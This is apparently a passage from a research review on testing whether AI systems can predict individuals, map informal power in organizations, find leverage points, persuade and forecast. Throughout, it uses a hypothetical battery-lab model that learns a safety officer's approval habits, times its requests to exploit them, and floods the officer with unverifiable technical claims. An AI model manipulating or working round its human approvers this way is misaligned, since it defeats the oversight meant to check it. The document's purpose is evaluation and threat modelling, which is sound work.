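In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed households for 41 years, and scored the twins on 183 questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. Results improved as the model received more of each person's history, though with diminishing returns.

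Both teams calculated the correlation question by question, so the choice of score does not explain the gap this time. The gap more likely comes from how closely the history relates to the questions. The panel recorded more than 900 answers per person in 2023 alone, and a history that long will often include a question similar to the one the model has to predict. The studies by Peng's team used new topics and materials. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within one data set. The question-specific differences captured by the model's predictions made up 13.4 points of the variance on ten questions about support for public policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 unrelated questions. Differences between people were about equally stable in both groups of questions.

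Relevance may also explain why studies disagree about whether twins resemble the people they simulate. Peng and colleagues found that twins with full histories gave answers closer to those of a generic model, which had no personal information, than to those of the real person. In the later version of their paper, Park and colleagues found the reverse. Their simulations, given both interviews and survey answers, agreed with the person on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation on 64%. The survey answers included responses to other questions from the same General Social Survey. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

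Another approach is to reorganize each person's survey history. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, turned the transcripts of 100 *Twin-2K-500* participants into profiles with three parts: background, ways of making decisions, and values. Accuracy rose by 1.27 percentage points on one small model and 1.19 on another. Most of the gain came from the values part of the profile and from questions about whether to buy a product. When each of the 17 tasks counts equally, only one of the two overall gains remains significant.

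In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, the same three researchers, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), had more success with a narrower problem. They had a language model identify which survey answers help to predict purchases, using 20 people and 20 products. It chose seven questions about spending restraint and a taste for distinctive brands. Compared with using the full transcript, this method raised accuracy on 30 new people and 20 new products from 57.3% to 62.3% against one round of answers, and from 55.8% to 62.6% against another. Participants' own answers were consistent 85% of the time, so the improved twins were still closer to chance on these yes-or-no choices than to human consistency. The results do not show whether the method beats the item average, but they suggest that a system that picks out the few relevant facts about a person may predict better than one that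 reads everything.

More training on human answers has been less successful. In one model that Ahn and colleagues examined, fine-tuning raised the spread of answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But recovery of the question-specific differences fell from 4.31 points to 1.71, because much of the added variation was assigned to the wrong people.

Other studies of the same data found similar results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer models on the 17 tasks and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins could reproduce an experiment's average result but revealed little about which people departed from it.

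All these twins were given people's answers to researchers' questions. A system inside an organization would more often have messages written for other reasons. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave GPT-4 and three open models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and the models did worst on people with unusually high or low scores. That is a serious weakness for a strategist, since the unusual person is often the one who objects. However, these were older models, and a casual post probably contains less about someone's habits at work than a year of emails about furnace bookings.

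### Stating a belief and using it

Survey tests cover people's attitudes and choices, while theory-of-mind tests cover what someone believes, including false beliefs. In the classic version, a character puts an object somewhere, another character moves it without the first one seeing, and the model has to predict where the first will look for it. Many tests for language models are variations on this story, and words such as "sees" and "thinks" often reveal that the test is about what the characters believe.

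*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories without such clues. In one, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and a shopper called Mary picks it up and walks to the till. The model answers three questions: is Mary likely to know about the mould, will she pay for the crisps or report them, and if she pays, is that reasonable? The other two answers should follow easily from the first. Mary does not know about the mould, so she will pay, and doing so is reasonable.

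Language models were better at identifying what a character knew than at predicting what the character would do. GPT-4o-mini was right about the character's knowledge in 93.0% of stories, but it predicted the action correctly in only 40.6% and judged the action correctly in 22.3%. Guessing would give 50%. Stronger models, including GPT-5, scored over 95% on the knowledge question and at least 30 points lower on predicting the action. The best model at predicting actions was o1-preview, with 84.1%.

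Scores below 50% suggest a systematic error. One of the two actions fits a person who knows the hidden fact, and the other fits a person who does not. Models that scored 40% or less must often have chosen what an informed shopper would do, even though they had just as often answered correctly that Mary was not informed. They did not apply that answer when predicting her action.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) defines the gap as accuracy on questions about mental states minus accuracy on questions that require using them, and reports attempts to close it in three small open models. On the *SimpleToM* stories, Llama-3.1-8B identified mental states with 99.4% accuracy and predicted actions with 28.9%. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on actions to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a related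 question brought it to 69.7%.

Giving the same model a worked example raised its accuracy on actions to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap also does not appear on every test. On a test using stories in which mental states change over time, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.3 points higher on questions about the changes, which seem harder, than on questions about identifying a state.

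These results make low scores hard to interpret. If a company reported that its materials model predicted actions with 29% accuracy, an auditor should ask how accurate it is after a reminder. The model may have the ability and only need prompting, so an argument that it lacks the ability would need low scores both with and without reminders. Gu's team tested no model newer than GPT-5, so the size of the gap in the latest systems is also uncertain.

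Neither test measures whether a model adapts its own behaviour to what someone else believes, which is the step that matters most to a strategist. A model can report that Mary does not know about the mould and predict that she will pay without having to decide what to tell her. A tester could measure this step by giving the model a task alongside a person with a false belief. For example, the task might require the furnace this afternoon while a technician wrongly thinks it is broken. In a second run, the technician knows that it works, and everything else stays the same. If the model sends the same message both times, it is not using the information about the technician's belief.

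A model's performance on stories is an unreliable guide to how well it acts on its predictions about a person. Models are better at stating beliefs than at predicting actions, which is a reason to suspect a gap between predicting and acting too, but there they could be better at acting. A model with long training in conversation might adjust smoothly to its listener and still fail to describe what the listener believes.

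### An opponent who reacts

Someone answering a questionnaire has no reason to outwit the person reading it. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for research on AI copies of personalities, treats the interview-based agents as the strongest evidence so far that a model can match a particular person. It adds that this evidence covers only recorded answers and tasks, not live interaction or long-term behaviour.

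A person's response in a conflict may depend on the forecast, unlike an answer to a survey. Like the lobbyist with the undecided council member, the model has to predict how the person will respond to its own move. That response also depends on what the person thinks the model's goal is, and this belief can change every time the model acts.

Suppose a twin of the safety officer correctly predicts that the officer approves four out of five requests that arrive late on a Friday. The model starts sending all its requests then. After three weeks the officer notices and begins to hold them until Monday. The forecast was accurate until the model acted on it and the officer changed habits in response. To do better, the model would have to predict how quickly this officer will notice such a pattern and what the officer will suspect afterwards. The economic games hardly test this ability. In the trust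 game one player responds to another's move, but neither spends weeks learning the other's tactics.

Live contact can also make prediction easier. A questionnaire test gives the model one attempt at each answer, from a fixed record. A system that talks to the safety officer every day can ask a question, watch the reaction and try something else. It may achieve its goal without being able to predict the officer's answers in advance.

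## Mapping organizations

Mapping an organization means working out who reports to whom, whose advice people take, and who can stop a decision. A system that perfectly predicts what a safety officer will do gains little if the officer's signature is a formality and someone else decides.

A test of this ability could target three kinds of knowledge. General knowledge of institutions covers how organizations tend to work, such as the fact that large purchases usually need a second signature. Formal structure is the official arrangement of a particular organization. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) lists its visible markers as job titles, reporting relationships and organizational charts, and notes that the hierarchy remains as people come and go. Informal structure covers whom people actually ask for advice and whose objection ends a discussion. It forms quickly, sometimes from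 stereotypes people held before they met, and people rarely write it down.

The company in the battery example can keep the laboratory's organization chart away from the model, but it can't easily remove general knowledge of institutions, which is spread through ordinary text. The model might also work out the informal structure from the laboratory's emails.

Formal structure is the easiest to test because an official answer exists. But a closed-book quiz can mislead, because a model that can look up the answer doesn't need to remember it. For example, *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes an agent that looks up committee assignments and roll-call votes in the US Congress.

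### Measuring informal structure in people

David Krackhardt, who studies social networks in organizations, formalized the standard method in 1987. Every member of an organization describes the ties among all the members, including ties they have no part in. With *N* people there are *N*² − *N* possible ties, because one person may ask another for advice without being asked in return.

In *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990), Krackhardt applied the method to a small firm that sold and maintained information systems. Of its 36 employees, 33 took part, answering the question "Who would this person go to for help or advice at work?" for each colleague. Their answers gave 33 maps of the same office, each with 1,056 possible ties. *A Latent Space Model for Cognitive Social Structures Data* (Sosa and Rodríguez, 2017) reports that one employee's map had 27 ties and another's had 430.

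Krackhardt built the "actual" advice network by counting a tie only if one person reported asking for advice and the other reported giving it. He then compared each employee's map with this network and had the employees rate one another's power. Employees with more accurate maps of the advice network were rated as more powerful, even after allowing for their formal rank and position in the network. Accuracy about friendships did not predict these ratings.

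The result supports treating knowledge of an organization's informal networks as a component of strategic knowledge, but it comes from one small firm and doesn't show whether this knowledge leads to power or powerful people simply hear more. In a presentation on network accuracy, Labianca (2013) cites two studies that instead link power to less accurate knowledge. In a 1998 study, people in higher formal positions understood the advice and friendship networks less accurately, and in a 2011 study, powerful people made more errors when learning an influence network. Perhaps people with enough formal power don't need to notice these networks, while an AI system with no official authority would.

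People are not very good at mapping the ties in their own organizations. *Omission and Commission Errors in Network Cognition and Network Estimation* (Yenigün, Ertan and Siciliano, 2016) compared employees' maps with the two-sided reports in five organizations, including Krackhardt's firm. On average, employees missed between 54% and 72% of the real ties and reported between 3% and 14% of the ties that did not exist. A model that misses half the ties in a laboratory test is therefore not reassuring, since it might still do better than most of the staff.

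An advice network is also incomplete. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, recommend that managers chart trust and everyday communication as well. Kilduff and Krackhardt (2008), in *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power*, point out that a list of the most powerful people may not be enough to anticipate support and resistance, because one also needs to know whether they act together and whom each influences.

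### Scoring two maps of a small office

A hypothetical office of seven has a head, an administrator, a deputy and four other staff. The administrator and the deputy go to the head for advice. The deputy and the four other staff go to the administrator. Nobody asks anyone else. The true map therefore has 7 ties out of a possible 42.

Two models each predict a map of who asks whom. Map A follows the organization chart and shows all six colleagues asking the head. Map B correctly shows all five people who ask the administrator and one of the two who ask the head. It also shows eight false ties among the deputy and the four other staff, in which no more than two people ask any one of them.

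| Guess | Real ties found (of 7) | False ties added | Possible ties judged correctly (of 42) | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 2 | 4 | 33 | 0.18 |
| Map B | 6 | 8 | 33 | 0.50 |
| Blank map | 0 | 0 | 35 | Counted as 0 |

Both maps are 79% accurate, but a map that predicted no advice ties would be 83% accurate, because most pairs of people in most offices have none. Map B does much better than the other map on the correlation between predicted and actual ties, which codes each possible tie as 1 or 0.

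Map B also shows whom people consult most, which is what a strategist would most want to know. It shows five people asking the administrator and one asking the head, when the true numbers are five and two. Map A shows nobody asking the administrator. A tester should report both kinds of error and check whether the model identified the people whom others consult most.

Map A is still useful as a baseline. Anyone with the organization chart could draw it, so a model shows knowledge of the informal structure only to the extent that its map does better than Map A. Map B's gain over Map A is 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. Subtracting the item average from a digital twin's score is the same precaution.

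Neither map shows who can block a decision. For example, the administrator may know how everything works, but only the head can sign. A test would need separate questions about vetoes. Choosing whom to approach once the map is known is a further ability.

### What researchers recovered before language models

Researchers mapped organizations from messages long before people could ask a chatbot to do it. In *Email as Spectroscopy*, Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman used only the record of who emailed whom at HP Labs, a corporate research laboratory, between November 2002 and February 2003. The data covered 185,773 messages among 485 employees. They linked any two people who had exchanged at least 30 messages, with at least five in each direction.

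Their algorithm then looked for links that acted as bridges. If two groups have only one link between them, every shortest path from one group to the other runs through it. The algorithm repeatedly removed the link that carried the most shortest paths, until the network split into separate groups. It found 66 groups, of which 49 lay within a single organizational unit. The other 17 crossed official boundaries, so an organization chart would not show them. Sixteen interviews with employees supported the results. In a drawing of the network, people near the top of the hierarchy tended to appear near the centre.

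The whole job took about two hours on an ordinary desktop computer. This is a problem for the company in the battery example, because finding bridges in a network is a mathematical task. A materials model that could write code might do it without any understanding of people, if it had access to the mail server.

The wording of messages can also indicate who holds power. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2012) studied how far people unconsciously copy each other's use of small words such as articles and prepositions. It analysed more than 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 between lawyers and justices at the US Supreme Court. People with less power copied more, and everyone copied powerful people more. When an editor became an administrator, both their copying of others and others' copying of them changed. People also copied more when they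 needed to persuade someone who disagreed with them. That kind of dependence may last only until a vote, and it does not appear on an organization chart. But the effects are subtle, and detecting them required a lot of conversation.

Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, left behind a large public collection of emails. Lam, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Power Networks*, trained neural networks to read the messages between two employees and predict which one was senior. The best accuracy was 80.4% from a single email thread and 83.0% from all the messages between the pair. The task excluded pairs of equal rank, so it was easier than mapping a whole company, where a model must first work out which people have any power over each other.

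In one message, a subordinate told a superior not to use a file-transfer site while the subordinate was away, and the network mistakenly labelled the subordinate as the superior. Lam and colleagues suggest that the subordinate's authority may have come from technical expertise. If so, the network correctly detected informal influence but was marked wrong because the answer key contained only formal rank.

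### What language models can infer

More recent studies ask general-purpose language models to infer roles, relationships and votes, usually without special training. Most test something related to the informal map rather than the map itself.

Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, gave seven models a company's archive of 27,188 Slack messages and asked them to estimate how much each employee knew about various topics. Compared with self-ratings from 27 employees, the best model's estimates (Gemini 2.5 Flash) were off by 21% on average. Having more messages from a person improved the estimates only slightly. An auditor would want to compare the 21% error with the error from giving everyone the average rating.

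Self-ratings are also a doubtful standard for scoring a model's answers. *The latent cognitive structures of social networks* (2023) describes a supervisor in Krackhardt's 1987 data who believed that 12 colleagues came for advice, while the consensus among the colleagues was that nobody did. A model that agreed with the colleagues would have lost marks if it had been scored against the supervisor's own account.

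In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that questions employees in simulated companies to recover facts about a data table. The facts are scattered among the employees. The agent has the organization chart but not the network of informal contacts through which the facts have spread. It starts with junior employees and moves anyone they recommend to the top of its list. In 864 simulations it recovered all the facts 94.9% of the time, sometimes without speaking to the one specialist who had known them all.

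That figure measures the facts recovered, not the accuracy of the agent's map, since an agent could collect every fact by questioning the whole company. Still, following recommendations would work in the battery laboratory, where a system seeking furnace time could ask whom to talk to and a helpful technician would probably tell it.

Predictions about legislatures are easier to check, because the votes are on record. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had language models imitate 710 members in 47 important votes. The models received basic facts about each member, including country and party, and anonymized speeches from the debate. The best model reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of each type of vote that the model identified with the share of its predictions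 of that type that were correct. Since about 77% of votes were in favour, always predicting a vote in favour would score 0.666.

The most useful single fact was the member's national party. Most of the result may therefore reflect formal structure, since someone who knew only the party lists could predict many of the votes. The best model almost never predicted abstentions, which are often deliberate and are the kind of behaviour that someone counting votes would most like to foresee.

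*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao et al., 2025) simulated the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Language models playing the members read economic data, debated and voted. The system predicted the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75% accuracy. This doesn't show that it correctly modeled who persuaded whom, because an economist might also predict the decisions well without considering the members at all.

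Some models already match people at judging whether a single tie exists, the smallest piece of an organizational map. In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed 26 models 20-second clips or transcripts of two people chatting and asked whether the pair already knew each other. The best model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a panel of people. The strongest models leaned towards answering "stranger", whereas people's answers were balanced. Across a whole office, that bias would produce a map with too few ties.

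There is little evidence on the strongest current models. Watanabe and Ishimaru chose their models in October 2025, and Kreutner and colleagues used older ones from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The results make it plausible that current models could draw the advice network of a real organization fairly well, but none of these studies had a model draw one and then checked it against what the members reported.

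### The missing answer key

The main obstacle is that testers rarely know the true informal structure. They can ask people, but people are unreliable even when describing themselves. Neal et al. (2016) recount a series of early studies that concluded that what people say about their communications "bears no useful resemblance to their behavior". Later researchers replied that people remember lasting patterns better than particular conversations. If so, a survey and an email log may disagree because they measure different things.

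The score also depends on the rule for combining the reports. Suppose the head of the seven-person office forgets that the deputy sometimes comes for advice. Krackhardt's rule counts a tie only when both sides report it, so this tie disappears from the true map. Map B had missed that tie, so its share of missed ties falls from 14% to zero, even though Map B hasn't changed. Another rule counts a tie when more than a set share of all employees report it. Sosa and Rodríguez call the choice of that share arbitrary, and found that setting it at half tended to understate how connected people were.

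Official votes avoid the problem of memory but hide much of what happened. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that roll-call votes can reflect party discipline and the choice of what comes to a vote rather than members' underlying positions. In the Federal Open Market Committee, all nineteen participants join the discussion but only twelve vote, and the vote count misses much of their disagreement. *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) used an index that detects this hidden disagreement from the wording of the published minutes. Adding the index to a forecast of US growth based on 123 public data series reduced the forecast's error by 4% to 6%, so the hidden disagreement contained information that those series lacked.

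Even disagreement scored from the committee's verbatim transcripts, which become public after five years, did not improve the forecast over the period they covered. A tester who wanted to know how divided the committee was would get different answers from the vote, the minutes and the transcripts.

Another difficulty with well-documented institutions is that models have been trained on text about them. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models' accuracy on forecasting questions was between 0.05 and 0.26 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the questions were settled before the models' training data ended rather than after. Kreutner and colleagues guarded against this by choosing Llama 3, whose training data ended before the first vote they tested. That precaution is not available for Enron, because a current model may have been trained on the emails, the court cases and several books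 about who really ran the company.

An invented company solves both problems, since its designers know the truth and no model has read about it. It also avoids the legal constraints on real company records, which *OrgForge* (2026) describes as an obstacle for security researchers who need realistic records with known labels. But invented companies are tidier than real ones. *OSynth* (2026) generated 160 workplaces with an average of about 13 people, each with its own meetings, emails and documents. *WinSyn* (2026) produces company emails but leaves out contact with outsiders and any company-specific culture or jargon. In the simulations by Zuin and colleagues, the hierarchy is a balanced tree and teammates always know each other, whereas in real offices some teammates rarely speak. Researchers can also use simulated companies to test whether a model acts on what it has worked out, which is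 a separate question from whether its map of the organization is right.

A better test of mapping would use a real, little-known organization whose staff agreed to take part. Researchers could survey the staff with Krackhardt's questions, give the model a few months of their emails, and ask it the same questions. They could then compare the model's map with the organization chart and the employees' own maps. If the model did better than the typical employee, it would be hard to claim that the model was ignorant of organizations. A score no better than the chart's would support that claim, provided the model had the full archive, suitable tools and enough time to use them.

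## Finding leverage points

A good map of an office does not show whom to approach, what to ask for, or when. That depends on how much difference each action would make. For an action *a* and a desired outcome *Y*:

effect of *a* = P(*Y* | do(*a*)) − P(*Y* | do(nothing))

leverage of *a* = effect of *a* ÷ cost of *a*

An action may require time, money or favours, or risk somebody noticing. Its leverage is the ratio of its effect to these requirements and risks. This ratio can mislead, because an email that raises the chance of success from 10% to 11% may have more leverage than a week of lobbying that raises it to 90%. A tester should therefore record the effect separately from the requirements and risks.

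Finding leverage depends on both predicting individuals and mapping organizations. If the action is to approach someone for support, then:

P(*Y* | do(approach)) = P(agrees) × P(*Y* | agrees) + P(refuses) × P(*Y* | refuses)

Estimating whether the person will agree is a matter of predicting individuals. Estimating what happens afterwards requires a map of the organization.

Suppose somebody in the seven-person office wants approval for a request that has a 10% chance if they approach nobody. The head's answer would be final, but the head has only a 20% chance of agreeing. The administrator has a 70% chance of agreeing to support the request, which would raise its chance of approval to 60%. If the administrator refuses, the chance stays at 10%. Approaching the head therefore gives a 20% chance of success, while approaching the administrator gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%.

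A model with knowledge of the office but not the people might assume that each person is equally likely to agree or refuse. It would estimate a 50% chance of success through the head and 35% through the administrator, so it would approach the head. A model with knowledge of the people, but only the organization chart as a guide to the office, would rate the administrator's support as worthless and also approach the head. Either gap in knowledge would lower the actual chance of success from 45% to 20%.

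A low score for finding leverage points may therefore come from a weakness in either of the other two abilities. A tester could isolate the choice by giving the model the map and the probabilities, which would leave mostly calculation.

### Choosing people in a network

The network researcher Stephen Borgatti formulated two versions of the key player problem. In the fragmentation version, the aim is to find the people whose removal would leave the fewest pairs able to reach each other, as when police try to break up a gang. In the reach version, the aim is to find the people who can reach the most others, directly or within a set number of steps, as when a health campaign looks for volunteers to spread its advice.

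Influence maximization adds chance to the problem. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos studied it in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* because of its use in viral marketing. In one of their models, each person who adopts an idea tries once to pass it to each contact and succeeds with probability *p*. The aim is to choose the starting group of a given size that spreads the idea to the most people on average.

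In the seven-person office, suppose that ideas travel from advisers to the people who ask them for advice. The methods then pick different people:

| Person | Pairs cut off if this person leaves (of 15) | People reached directly | People reached in any number of steps | Expected spread, *p* = 0.5 | Expected spread, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Administrator | 14 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
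| Deputy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The expected spread includes the person who starts. The four other staff have the same figures as the deputy, because nobody asks any of them for advice.

Removing the administrator would cut off almost everyone, while removing the head would cut off nobody. But the head can reach the whole office through the administrator, who cannot reach the head. The better person to start with depends on *p*, the probability that someone passes a message on to a given contact. A message reaches 1 + 5*p* people on average if it starts with the administrator, and 1 + 2*p* + 5*p*² − *p*³ if it starts with the head, because four of the staff hear from the head only through the administrator. The head is the better choice when *p* is above about 0.70.

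The number of possible combinations grows quickly with larger groups, and no known method efficiently finds the best group in every network. Kempe and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which picks the person with the largest expected spread, then whoever adds the most to that, and so on until the group is full. To pick two people in the office at *p* = 0.5, it starts with the administrator. Adding the head raises the expected spread from 3.5 to 4.75, while adding anyone else raises it only to 4.0, so the algorithm picks the head second, which gives the best possible pair.

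The greedy choice is not always the best. Suppose that in a larger company Ana can reach six people, while Ben and Carla can each reach five. Ben and Carla have no contacts in common, but three of Ana's contacts are also Ben's and the other three are also Carla's. The algorithm picks Ana first. Adding Ben or Carla then reaches only two more people, for a total of eight, whereas Ben and Carla together would have reached ten.

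Kempe and colleagues proved that the greedy group always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the spread of the best group of the same size. Suppose the best group has *k* members. At any step, adding all of them would close the gap between the current spread and the best one. Since each extra person adds less as the group grows, at least one of the *k* must close at least 1/*k* of the gap alone, and the algorithm picks someone at least as good. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. For two people, the remaining gap is at most a quarter, so the guarantee is 75%. The choice of Ana achieved 80%.

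The guarantee applies only to the map and probabilities the algorithm receives. If these are wrong, the group it picks may do badly in the real office. The guarantee also requires each extra person to add less as the group grows, which is not true of many decisions. If a proposal needs four votes out of seven, three votes achieve nothing without a fourth.

This calculation, like finding bridges in an email network, requires little understanding of people. A company can try to withhold the map and the probabilities from a materials model, but withholding the method would be very hard.

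### Rules, goals and moments

These methods identify only people, but a rule or a moment can also be a leverage point. Donella Meadows, who studied complex systems, used the term more loosely, for any place where a small shift can produce large changes throughout a system. *Places to Intervene in a System* (Meadows, 1999) ranks twelve such places. Numbers, such as quotas, are the least effective. Information flows, rules and goals rank progressively higher, and the mindset behind the system is near the top.

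In the battery laboratory, giving one team an extra hour of furnace time would change a number. Letting every team see the bookings would change the flow of information, and dropping the second signature would change a rule. Meadows ranks rules above numbers, which suggests trying the rule change first. Her ranking rests on experience and judgment, though, and no calculation could confirm it for this laboratory. Two experienced managers might rank the options differently, and a tester would then have no single correct answer to grade against.

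Meadows's original article, reprinted in Nonprofit Quarterly as *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), repeats a story from Jay Forrester, her teacher at MIT, that people in companies often know where a leverage point is but push it in the wrong direction. A test should therefore require a model to identify both the leverage point and the direction to push it.

### How far conversation moves people

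Choosing the right person achieves little if the model's writing has no effect. The best measurements of such effects come from experiments on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

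The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would achieve an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the immediate effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the conversation to the person:

- They gave the model the participant's first rating and written reasons for it.
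- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts about the participant.
- They used a second model, trained on the same kinds of information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no personalization method added more than one point in any study. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction.

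In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations. AI models shifted opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised about 15 pence more than the canvassers from each participant's £1 bonus.

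The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human writing speed, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The number of claims predicted the size of the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, the listener's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

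Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. However, the versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one study and 0.18 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

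### What the small gain from personalization means

If predicting individuals were the main source of influence, information about the listener should have helped much more. Other studies of personalization have had mixed results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic facts about its opponent, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic message. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests the findings conflict because researchers personalize in different ways. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

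This is a problem for the company with the materials model, because models in these experiments could be persuasive with little information about the listener, provided they could make many claims about the subject. A materials model has enough information about furnaces to send a safety officer dozens of technical claims in favour of a longer run, and the officer might not have time to check them. An expert may be harder to persuade than a member of the public, though. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

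The experiments do not rule out that predicting individuals matters for strategy, partly because even the models without personal information could learn from the listener's replies. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same models. Some of that difference may come from adapting to the person, although a conversation also leaves room for more facts.

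The models also had fairly little personal information about the listeners, and digital twins built from much longer records still predict individuals poorly. A small gain might only mean that the models lacked a good enough picture of the listeners. The models were also limited to arguing, and knowing what an undecided council member wants is much more useful to a lobbyist who can offer a bus route than to one who can only argue.

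Most importantly, the researchers assigned the participants, so the models never chose whom to approach. In the petition study, a campaigner with a limited number of conversations would have done better by finding existing supporters than by talking to people at random. Predicting individuals may therefore help more in choosing whom to approach than in choosing what to say. A test that assigns listeners at random cannot measure how much prediction helps in choosing them.

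### Political forecasting in late 2026

Choosing an action also requires predicting what will happen without it, which is closer to ordinary forecasting. AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters at this. The main benchmark is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its dataset questions come from statistical series on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy, and its market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

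*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports forecasting scores for October on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialized AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 on average, and language models without special tuning just over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% probability to each of a series of events, all of which then happened, would also score 68.9, so even the best forecasters are far from perfect.

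AI forecasting has improved quickly on market questions, which often concern one-off events and depend more on judgment. In April, superforecasters still led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

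Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares current AI with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters receive the current market price on market questions. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price, so a system can score well by staying close to it.

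In a separate contest that avoids the problem of old human forecasts, the forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. A year earlier, they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, however, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

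Together, these results put the best AI systems roughly level with top human forecasters. The scores cover economics and other subjects as well as politics, so they do not show whether this holds for politics alone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that AI has come close on social and political questions, after arguing the opposite a year earlier. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes the change largely to speed. A system can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every step on how often similar things have happened before. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

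De Neufville adds that a single probability is of limited use to decision makers, who also need to know what would make the event more or less likely.

### Scoring an action nobody took

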